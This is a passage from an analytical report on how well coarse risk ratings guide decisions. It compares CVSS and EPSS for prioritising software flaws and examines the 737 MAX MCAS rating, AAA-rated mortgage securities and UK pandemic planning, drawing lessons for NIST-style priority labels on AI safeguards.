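*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), the best-known test of whether CVSS scores match actual attacks, uses a method from medicine. In the 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of similar people who didn't have the disease. The paper treats exploited flaws as the patients and a high CVSS score as the suspected risk factor.

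The study used 49,599 flaws from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and 1,277 that the antivirus company Symantec had seen attackers use. It drew 400 random samples from the database, each with the same kinds of impact as the exploited flaws, and compared the flaws that scored 6 or more with the rest. It did the same for flaws with publicly available attack code and for flaws targeted by attack kits that criminals sell to one another.

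| Where the flaws came from | Exploited, score of 6 or more | Exploited, lower score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General database | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 points |
| Public attack code exists | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 points |
| Criminal attack kits | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 points |

A flaw's source was a far better guide than its score to whether attackers were using it. Even a low-scoring flaw in a criminal kit was more likely to be in use than a high-scoring one with public attack code, although the 20 per cent figure is based on only ten flaws.

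In the journal version of the study, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high score is equivalent to picking flaws at random. The 2013 figures help explain this conclusion. In the general sample, 960 of 1,249 flaws scored 6 or more. Fixing them all would have covered 48 of the 52 exploited flaws, but it would have meant fixing 77 per cent of the sample. Of the flaws fixed, 5 per cent would have been exploited ones, compared with 4.2 per cent if flaws had been chosen at random.

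Stricter thresholds do better than random selection, however. In the full database, 14 per cent of flaws scored 9 or more, and these included about 48 per cent of the flaws Symantec had seen in attacks, more than three times the share expected by chance. CVSS did worse in the samples partly because Allodi and Massacci matched them by impact, which is part of the score. The full counts may overstate its performance, since Symantec's products did not monitor all software equally. A team that fixed only flaws scoring 9 or more would still have missed over half of the exploited ones, and a fifth of the exploited flaws scored below 6.

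### Predicting attacks instead of rating severity

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It comes from FIRST, an association of security response teams that also maintains CVSS. An early test in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) showed that a security team could gain little by adjusting the CVSS threshold. Fixing only flaws scored 10 gave 14.9 per cent coverage and 9.5 per cent efficiency. Fixing all flaws scored 9 or higher raised coverage to 25 per cent and lowered efficiency to 8.5 per cent.

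*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) described the third version of EPSS. Sensor networks around the world had collected 6.4 million records of exploitation activity between July 2016 and December 2022. The records involved 12,243 of the 192,035 flaws published by then. A machine-learning model used 1,477 characteristics of each flaw, such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, its CVSS answers and whether attack code was public. Jacobs and colleagues trained the final model on a year of data ending in October 2022, then tested its predictions against attacks in the 30 days from 1 December.

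| Flaws to fix | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores, version 2 | about 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| Highest EPSS scores, version 3 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Flaws on CISA's exploited list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

For the same effort, choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS covered about twice as many exploited flaws as choosing at random, and choosing by EPSS version 3 covered six times as many. Fixing every flaw rated High or Critical under CVSS would have covered 82 per cent of exploited flaws, but it required fixing 58.1 per cent of all flaws. Reaching the same coverage with EPSS required fixing 7.3 per cent.

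The last row of the table refers to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which began in 2021. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers have used it, it matters to US government systems or critical infrastructure, and a fix or workaround exists. These conditions help explain the low coverage. The catalogue records past attacks, so it gives no warning of flaws that attackers haven't yet used.

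EPSS had some advantages in this test. Its developers ran the test and judged success with data from the same sensor networks that supplied its training data. They also counted any recorded attempt as exploitation, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. Sensors at the edges of company networks detect mass scanning well but quiet, targeted intrusions poorly. EPSS's lead is probably too large to depend entirely on these choices, but it is weaker evidence for a company worried about spies than for one worried about automated attacks.

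Because EPSS gives probabilities, Jacobs and colleagues could also check how closely they matched actual exploitation. They found an average squared error of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Exploitation is rare, which makes a low error easy to achieve. A program that gave every flaw a 4 per cent chance would have scored about 0.04.

A better method is evidence that a team misdirected its effort only if the team could have used that method. In 2013 few companies had access to criminal attack kits, so following CVSS severity ratings may have been their best option. EPSS scores, which estimate how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited, have been free to download since 2021, so that justification is now weaker.

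### The position in 2025 and 2026

Empirical Security, the company that develops EPSS, repeated the comparison for the model's fourth version in *Introducing EPSS v4* (March 2025). Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more meant fixing 50.7 per cent of all flaws. This covered 74.6 per cent of exploited flaws, but only about 6 per cent of the flaws fixed were exploited. EPSS achieved similar coverage by fixing 6 per cent of all flaws, and 47 per cent of those were exploited. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) reports a further improvement of 23 per cent on a measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest.

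Outside researchers got a less clear-cut result. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each system's scores as they stood 30 days after a flaw's publication, so that later information could not affect the ranking. They then counted how many flaws in each system's top 5 per cent CISA added to its catalogue in the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later additions to the catalogue | In the CVSS list | Possible range for CVSS | In the EPSS list |
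|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March to December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 3 to 9 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 1 to 5 | 3 |

The range exists because many flaws have the same CVSS score. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the list had to be filled from 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave the places to the flaws published earliest. A different tie-breaking rule could have put as few as three or as many as nine of the 40 on the list. CVSS allows up to 101 different scores and still shows range compression, so adding levels to a scale doesn't fix the problem if most of the important items get the same few scores.

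EPSS was ahead in 2025 under any tie-breaking rule. The 2026 result depends on the rule, and 11 flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion. Both lists missed 21 of the 40 flaws in 2025 and six of the 11 in 2026. The test was harder than the developers' own because it left out flaws already in the catalogue and measured a different outcome over a longer period. Martinuz and Ceravolo also used the fourth version of EPSS, because the fifth came out after their last decision date.

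A proposal published by NIST deals with another gap. According to Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, EPSS gives scores that are too low for flaws that attackers have already used, and catalogues of such flaws may be incomplete. Their metric combines a flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period, into a lower estimate of the probability that someone has already exploited it:

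1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A flaw with a 5 per cent chance of being exploited in each of twelve periods has a 46 per cent chance of being exploited at least once. In one example, a flaw in a website plug-in never scored above 0.16, but its combined probability of exploitation was 0.70. A team that looked only at the flaws with the highest scores each month might never have reached this one.

Mell and Spring say the metric's margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test it aren't public. The metric also doesn't replace CISA's catalogue. Even selecting every flaw with a probability above 0.1 captured no more than 60 per cent of the flaws CISA had listed. Most of the rest were individually unlikely to be exploited, but there are so many such flaws that attackers will use some of them.

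### More flaws, found by AI

AI has made the choice harder by adding to the backlog. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. If about half of them score 7 or more, as in the comparison for EPSS version 4, the old threshold would select some 50,000 new flaws in less than a year. A company has to fix only those in software it uses, but there could still be far more of those than it can manage. Jacobs and colleagues cite research that found companies fixed, on average, about 15 per cent of their open flaws in a month.

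In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws found by AI, according to VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws. That share may not be unusually low, since Mell and Spring's method gave 1.5 per cent for all flaws published between March 2023 and January 2025, and many AI-found flaws had been public for only a few months.

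The kind of flaw may matter as much as the number. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Such flaws tend to get high CVSS scores, so AI discoveries could put even more flaws near the top of the scale, making the label less useful when teams need it more.

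Fixing the wrong flaws can also do harm. Hendrix and Faler describe outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and others, which suggested that rushing to install fixes was breaking systems. A company following a rule with 6 per cent efficiency takes that risk about seventeen times for each exploited flaw it fixes.

### "Severity, not risk"

Defenders of CVSS reply that these studies test it on a task it was never meant for. The base score, the one listed in public databases, measures how severe a flaw is in itself. CVSS also has metrics for current threats and for the user's own systems, which a team is supposed to assess before deciding what to fix. On this view, regulators and managers are at fault for treating severity as risk.

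Expected harm depends partly on severity, which EPSS leaves out, along with the cost of repair. Suppose one flaw has a 20 per cent chance of exploitation and would cost a company $50,000 if exploited, while another has a 2 per cent chance and would cost $10 million. The expected harms are $10,000 and $200,000, yet EPSS would rank the first flaw higher. Coverage and efficiency also ignore severity, because they count every exploited flaw equally. They therefore favour a system that predicts exploitation over one that rates severity, and they can't show how much harm either would prevent.

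The defence is less convincing as an excuse for the label, because the misuse was easy to predict and partly official policy. Allodi and Massacci quote a NIST-certified protocol with instructions for organisations to use base scores to help prioritise repairs. Jacobs and colleagues point out that only the base score is assigned and distributed on a large scale. A busy team that receives a number out of 10 and the word "Critical", but no estimate of threat, will probably use them to set priorities. In a survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85 per cent of CVSS users considered the system inconsistent, but 80 per cent still found it useful.

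A regulator that sets a bad deadline for fixing software flaws is responsible for it, but a company that follows the rule still spends money on the wrong flaws. People who publish a label can reasonably ignore rare or perverse misreadings of it, but when most users will read it the same way, the publishers should test the label as those users will apply it.

NIST's draft AI profile correctly cautions that organisations may need to change its priorities, and the CVSS documentation correctly explains what a base score measures. Neither helps much when a manager sees only a priority of 1 or a score of 9.8 in a spreadsheet. Such a caution is more convincing when the publisher also supplies the missing information, as FIRST has done with EPSS, which estimates how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited. It seems fair to hold NIST's profile to the same standard.

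### A decision tree that ends in an action

Another response is to stop publishing a score and tell the team what to do. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and released the first version of an alternative the following year. Its Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree, a short series of questions in which each answer leads to a branch. In the version for organisations that install fixes, the questions are:

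1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is attack code public?
2. How exposed is the affected system to attackers?
3. Can an attacker automate the attack?
4. How badly would a successful attack affect people's safety and the organisation's work?

Each path through the tree ends in one of four actions: defer the fix, include it in scheduled maintenance, fix it sooner than scheduled, or fix it immediately. If attackers are already using an automated attack on a flaw in a company's public payment system, the tree leads to an immediate fix. The same flaw would have the same CVSS base score on an isolated test machine, but the tree would lead to a less urgent action there because a break-in would do little harm.

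The tree's actions are still ordinal labels, but nobody has to guess whether "High" means important or urgent, and nobody multiplies ranks. Its designers still had to judge which answers lead to which action. The tree also doesn't show which of fifty "immediate" fixes to start with, and a team that answers the questions carelessly will get a poor recommendation.

Researchers can't easily calculate coverage and efficiency for SSVC, because the right answers differ between organisations, but they can show that it ranks flaws differently from other systems. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared SSVC with CVSS, EPSS and Microsoft's index on 600 Microsoft flaws. According to a summary in *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), only five flaws appeared in the top 100 under all four systems. Some disagreement is natural when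 systems measure different things, but a company's choice of system could change most of the flaws it prioritises.

US policy has moved towards this approach. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. According to FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, the priority depends on four factors: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control it gives the attacker. The software company Automox describes the result as an SSVC decision tree that replaces deadlines based on CVSS severity. The shortest deadline is now three days, and some flaws can wait until the next system upgrade.

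The directive is too new to know whether it prevents more attacks, but it shows that a government can replace a universal rating with a few questions about the organisation's own systems. NIST could do something similar for AI by asking, for example, whether strangers can send text to an agent and whether the agent can spend money without approval. A company that answered yes to both would get a different first task from one that runs an internal forecasting model.

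### How far the comparison reaches

Sensors can detect attacks on software, and each flaw has a public identification number, so researchers can count the flaws that attackers exploited. They mostly have no way to count the harms that AI safeguards prevent. If a company trains its staff to recognise fake voices and loses no money to fraud that year, the training may have stopped three attempts or none. EPSS version 4 was trained on around 12,000 exploited flaws a month, and no comparable record exists for AI incidents.

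A software fix usually removes one flaw completely, while most AI safeguards only reduce a risk by an uncertain amount. Even with a record of where AI incidents caused harm, a team would still have to estimate how much of that harm each control could have prevented.

Even for software, attack records don't show what would have happened if companies had prioritized flaws differently. If companies fix flaws with a CVSS score of 9.8 first, attackers may turn to other, unfixed flaws. The 9.8s would then rarely appear in attack data, and CVSS would look like a worse guide than it was. An effective AI safeguard could be misjudged in the same way. If a filter stopped nearly every attempt to manipulate a chatbot, the company's incident log would contain few such cases, and a reviewer who set priorities from that log might recommend cutting the filter.

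## Coarse ratings in aircraft design, mortgage securities and pandemic planning

Software flaws are common enough for researchers to count how often severity ratings picked out the wrong ones. Disasters are too rare for that, but official inquiries often follow them and can trace how a single rating came about and what people did because of it. The three cases are a flight-control system, a type of mortgage investment and the UK's pandemic planning. None involves AI, and the ratings applied to hazards or investments instead of controls, so the cases are only indirect evidence about labels like NIST's.

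### A flight-control failure rated "major"

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to bring the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Two sensors measured the wings' angle to the air, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

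Aircraft makers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. By industry convention, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). This meant that the failure would be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control, reduce its backup systems or give the crew more work.

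The rating depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, examined this assumption in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over 1 degree in those four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. The panel found no studies that supported these times. In a NASA study of abnormal events, airline pilots had taken much longer, even when they expected the event.

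Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. In a real aircraft, the likely cause was a false sensor reading, which would set off several other alarms at once. The control column would shake to warn of a stall, and messages would show that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing left all of this out of the tests because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the stabiliser movement, whatever its cause.

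In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but not the last few, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a similar fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That crew apparently switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. They seem to have switched the motor on again shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

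A different Lion Air crew had flown the first aircraft on its previous flight, with the same sensor fault, and landed safely. They also switched off the motor, then turned it back on and had to switch it off again. A crew could therefore handle the failure, as Boeing had assumed, but not reliably enough to be the main protection. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

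Boeing had also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's balance after each. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the false reading continued, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot finished correcting the previous movement. If the crew corrected only part of each movement, the stabiliser would end up further out of position after each activation.

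### What a higher rating might have changed

The label affected how closely engineers examined the failure. The NTSB explains that the severity level determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, which found that a major rating did not require Boeing to carry out a failure mode and effects analysis. Nor did Boeing have to carry out a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Only failures rated hazardous or catastrophic required these analyses.

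A fault tree would have shown that one false sensor reading was enough to activate MCAS. An engineer who saw this might well have asked why the software didn't check the other sensor. Doing so would have been feasible, since the aircraft already carried both. FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service, lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. Boeing's revised software compares readings from both sensors.

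However, a higher rating might not have led Boeing to use both sensors. Boeing did rate one MCAS failure condition as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million, and still did not use both. JATR found that Boeing met the limit by multiplying the system's chance of failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular range of conditions. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as one time in 10,000. The panel did not consider this calculation a standard way to show compliance.

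JATR also reported a perception that Boeing used its hazard analyses to document a design it had already chosen. If so, the engineers might have put the same assumed four-second pilot response into a fault tree and reached the same conclusion. Evidence against that assumption was available from a simulator test, described in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the failure and found the result catastrophic.

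A rating at the top of a scale can also hide a problem. Boeing had analyzed a case in which one angle sensor stopped working while the other gave a false reading. It had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But the crashes began with a single faulty sensor. This failure is much more likely, and preparing for the combination did not protect the aircraft against it. Suppose each sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000 and stops working equally often. If the failures are independent, the first sensor would stop working while the second gave a false reading on one flight in 10 billion.

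The major rating probably resulted from the mistaken belief about pilots. But because of the rating, Boeing did not have to do two analyses that might have exposed the mistake, so the rating seems to have done some harm of its own. According to AirlineRatings, another aviation news site, the Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong and inconsistent with a major rating.

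The crashes had causes besides the rating. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was improperly calibrated. JATR found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Better maintenance or closer oversight could have prevented a crash even with the same rating.

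### Triple-A ratings on pooled mortgages

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought large numbers of home loans, pooled them and sold investors claims on the borrowers' repayments. They divided these claims into layers called tranches. If borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche absorbed the losses until it was worthless, and then the next one up began to lose money. Investors in the top tranche lost money only if losses on the pool were very large.

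Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Fitch graded each tranche on the scale they already used for company bonds, from AAA down to C. This scale was much finer than Boeing's. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces a Fitch table with 20 grades. In theory, the ratings only ranked tranches by risk, but investors could treat them as estimates of the probability of default.

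A pool of two bonds shows why those estimates were fragile. Suppose each bond has a probability p of default, and the top tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of that is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between the defaults, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when the bonds always default together. With p at 10 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Chance that the top tranche defaults |
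|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Each bond has the same risk in every row, so an agency could estimate the risk of every bond correctly and still misjudge the top tranche by a factor of ten. Two monitors with a shared blind spot present the same problem.

Coval and colleagues simulated larger pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 per cent chance of default over five years, investors recovered half the value of a bond that defaulted, and the correlation between defaults was 0.2. The lowest tranche absorbed the first 6 per cent of losses and the middle tranche the next 6 per cent. The top tranche earned an AAA rating, although the bonds would have been rated BB.

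They then combined the middle tranches from 40 of these pools into a new pool and divided it into tranches in the same way. The middle tranche of the new pool was also rated AAA. The next table shows how changing one assumption affected the ratings, with plus and minus signs omitted.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.6 | Default chance of 7.5% | Default chance of 10% |
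|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, first pool | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Middle, first pool | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Top, second pool | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle, second pool | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |

Doubling the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the second pool's middle tranche from AAA to B, although the expected loss on the original bonds did not change. In Fitch's table, the annual default rate is 0.02 per cent for AAA bonds and about 2.6 per cent for even the safest B bonds, which is 130 times as high.

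A tranche's rating could fall even when its expected payment barely changed. When the bonds' chance of default doubled to 10 per cent, the first pool's top tranche fell to A, but its expected payment fell by only 0.01 per cent. The ten highest grades cover default rates from 0.02 to 0.75 per cent a year, so a small change in risk can move a safe investment by several grades. Under the same change, the second pool's middle tranche fell below the lowest grade and lost half its expected payment.

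*The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, describes how banks put together such second-round pools, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They bought BBB tranches that were hard to sell, pooled them and sold most of the result as AAA. The rating agencies accepted that if one security failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time. But many of the mortgages came from similar places and years, and when the US housing market fell, borrowers across the country defaulted together.

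Moody's rated $869 billion of mortgage securities AAA in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, a news report on one of the Commission's hearings. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of the 30 AAA tranches of one kind that Merrill Lynch issued in 2007 were eventually downgraded to junk. These figures show how often the agencies lowered their ratings, not how much money investors lost.

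### Decisions that relied on the ratings

Some of the neglect followed directly from the AAA rating. International rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, so a bank that bought them had less capital to absorb losses if the rating was wrong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had relied blindly on the rating agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that he would have seen no reason to look into the bank's $40 billion of mortgage investments, because their ratings were so high.

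A holding of that size would probably have prompted questions if it had no rating. A Foundational label could similarly discourage a busy manager from asking questions about a control.

But many banks believed the investments were sound regardless of their letter ratings. The Commission found that firms that had created or insured the securities, such as Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and AIG, suffered some of the greatest losses. They had trusted their own models and kept the tranches that seemed safest, so they had already misjudged the risk before the securities were rated.

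The agencies may also have known that the securities were riskier than their ratings implied. The finance researchers Griffin and Tang found that one agency had raised ratings above the results of its own model. If it had followed the model and its own default standards, AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. A US Senate subcommittee blamed the agencies' business model, in which the banks that issued the securities also paid for the ratings. The subcommittee said in a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis for money.

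Money is probably not the whole explanation. An issuer could shop around for the most generous agency, but *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that two or three agencies had rated more than 80 per cent of tranches, which left less room for this. The paper also blames models that ignored how a weak economy makes many borrowers default together. People in the industry knew about this weakness. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call in which Fitch staff said their models would "break down completely" if house prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period.

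If an AI supplier pays an assessor to rate its safeguards, a more detailed scale won't make the assessor independent. Even an independent assessor can be wrong if all the safeguards depend on the same untested assumption.

### Two entries for a pandemic

The UK government's 2017 National Risk Register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases. It rated the impact of each using a "reasonable worst case", a single severe but plausible scenario.

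| Entry | People with symptoms | Deaths | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Up to half the population | 20,000 to 750,000 | Highest of five |
| Emerging infectious diseases | Several thousand | Up to 100 | Third of five |

Covid-19 belonged in the second row because a coronavirus caused it. By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving the disease, which was well within the range for influenza but more than 2,000 times the figure for emerging diseases. The government had considered a pandemic this deadly, but it expected only influenza to cause one.

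The small scenario reasonably described recent experience. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), two earlier diseases caused by coronaviruses, had infected only a few people in the UK. But the scenario left out the chance that the next new virus would spread more easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new disease has a 99 per cent chance of killing 100 people and a 1 per cent chance of killing 200,000. The expected toll is about 2,100 deaths, and a planner who considered only the likely outcome would miss 95 per cent of it.

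The distinction mattered because the two kinds of disease call for different preparations. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. Planners assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the consequences. The stockpile of antiviral drugs was useful against influenza but not against a coronavirus. The country had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could quickly expand to the whole population.

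The first report of the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (July 2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It criticised planners' reliance on single scenarios and found that they had paid too little attention to preventing a disease from spreading and to how one emergency can worsen another. It recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including combinations of risks and long-term effects.

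A better plan was probably available. South Korea had expanded its testing and contact tracing after a MERS outbreak in 2015. Participants in a 2016 UK exercise based on MERS had discussed contact tracing, quarantine and supplies of protective equipment. The Inquiry thought that better preparation could have avoided some of the pandemic's human harm and financial cost. It could not say how much, because the outcome also depended on ministers' decisions after the virus arrived.

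The 2011 strategy predates the 2017 ratings, so the ratings did not cause it. Both seem to have followed from a belief among officials and their advisers that influenza was by far the most likely cause of a serious pandemic. They had good reason to believe this, because influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Listing emerging diseases separately from influenza in the register then made it harder to notice what the strategy left out. A minister who looked up emerging diseases would have found a modest risk with its own entry and might have assumed that entry covered SARS-like viruses.

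The country wasn't ready for an influenza pandemic either, even though influenza was at the top of the impact scale. In October 2016 the government tested its plans in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, and concluded that they would not be enough for a severe one. Some of the follow-up work stalled when officials moved to planning for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. Raising emerging diseases to the same level as influenza might therefore have changed the written plans without producing the equipment and staff to carry them out.

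### What a finer scale would have changed

All three ratings went wrong mainly because of the estimates and assumptions behind them. More levels would have made little difference on their own.

| Case | Levels | What the assessment left out | Likely effect of adding levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 4 | Slow responses, several alarms at once, repeated activation | Small, unless engineers had tested their assumptions |
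| Mortgage securities | About 20 | How often borrowers would default together | Almost none |
| Emerging diseases | 5 for impact | A new virus that spread widely | Almost none |

The pandemic case is the clearest example of a hidden tail. The register used one small outbreak to represent a wide range of possible diseases. Even on a scale with 100 levels, a scenario with 100 deaths would have ranked far below one with 750,000. Officials needed at least one more scenario, in which a virus other than influenza spread as widely as influenza could.

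The problem with MCAS was that the same false reading triggered the software and set off other alarms, which distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct it. An analyst who assessed the stabiliser movement and the alarms separately could have concluded that a crew could handle either one. Splitting "major" into upper and lower halves would not have helped, because the alarms would still have been missing from the simulator.

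The mortgage ratings missed the risk of extreme losses from many borrowers defaulting together. One borrower's default did little damage, but thousands of defaults with a common cause could wipe out tranches that investors thought were almost riskless. The scale already had 20 grades, and the distinctions between the top ones were arguably finer than the agencies' knowledge could support. To distinguish a yearly default rate of 0.02 per cent from one of 0.06 per cent, an agency needs to know very accurately how strongly defaults are correlated, and these agencies had little data on loans to risky borrowers.

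Coval and colleagues add that even an exact rating would have shown only how likely an investment was to fail, not under what conditions. Suppose two bonds each have a 1 per cent chance of default in a year. One defaults only if a hurricane hits a particular city, and the other only in a severe recession. They deserve the same rating, but the second is worse for a bank whose other investments would also lose value in a recession. A risk manager has to look at everything the bank owns to see the difference.

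However, the number of levels mattered in two places. The boundary between major and hazardous decided whether Boeing had to do certain analyses, and the boundary below AAA affected how much capital a bank had to hold. A small error near either boundary could lead to a large change in precautions. Adding levels would reduce this effect only if the requirements also rose more gradually. For example, every failure that depended on a quick human response could require a basic fault tree, and more severe failures could require more detailed work. Similarly, JATR recommended that the FAA re-examine all major hazards for which the crew's response was a key protection.

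This is also the easiest lesson to try on an AI system. Suppose a company gives a low priority to restricting an agent's permissions because it expects staff to stop the agent within a minute of a fault. If the agent changes 20 customer records a minute, a fault would damage about 20 records. But if the fault also sets off a dozen other alarms and staff take ten minutes to find the cause, it would damage about 200. The company could run a drill with all the alarms on before setting the priority. If staff were slow, restricting the agent's permissions might deserve a much higher priority.

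### The limits of cases that ended badly

These cases are well known because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often coarse ratings fail. Suppose engineers rate 10,000 hazards and one rating contributes to a crash. Investigators will study that rating in detail and probably find serious faults in it. Nobody will investigate the other 9,999 ratings to find out whether they were sound or had the same faults without causing harm.

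Aviation's wider safety record is more favourable to ratings. JATR's chairman noted that airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and that US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years. Aircraft makers used hazard categories throughout that period. It would be hard to argue from this record that four-level ratings usually lead to disaster, though it doesn't prove that the categories made flying safer, since training, maintenance and many other things also improved.

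Credit ratings also had a good record before agencies applied them to pooled mortgages. In Fitch's figures for company bonds, 0.19 per cent of those rated AAA defaulted within ten years, compared with 3.74 per cent of those rated BBB and 27.67 per cent of those rated B. All 20 grades were in the right order. The same scale failed on pooled mortgages, for which the agencies had less data and correlation mattered far more. The mortgage case is therefore better evidence against moving a scale to a new kind of risk than against rating scales in general. That is a concern for AI safeguards, many of which are new and have no comparable record.

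Choosing disasters as case studies also hides ratings that were too high, because inquiries into disasters mostly find risks that people rated too low. A rating that is too high can waste money unnoticed for years, since the feared event never happens and the spending seems to have worked. A reader who studied only disasters might wrongly conclude that organisations should raise all their ratings.

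Inquiries also judge with hindsight. Once investigators know that a false sensor reading caused two crashes, that fault stands out from the hundreds of others that engineers had to consider. Some of the warnings in these cases, including the test pilot's slow response and the 2016 MERS exercise, were recorded before the disasters, which makes them stronger evidence than explanations worked out afterwards. But inquiries rarely count the warnings that proved to be false alarms.

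Researchers can measure how often ratings fail only if they choose a sample before knowing the outcomes, as they did when they compared software flaws with later attacks. For example, they could take every failure that aircraft makers rated major over a decade, then count how many contributed to accidents and how many had much worse effects than expected. The same method could work for AI if companies recorded the reason for each priority label and the harm they expected, then published the outcome of every labelled risk, including those that never caused an incident.

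## Multi-criteria analysis and quantitative risk models as alternatives

A company choosing AI safeguards this year can't wait a decade for records that show which priority labels were right, but it can use a more explicit method than a label. In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a team scores its options on several objectives and decides how much each objective counts. In quantitative risk modelling, analysts estimate the harm with and without a safeguard. Both methods take far more work than reading a priority label, and both can give wrong results.

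### Scoring three safeguards

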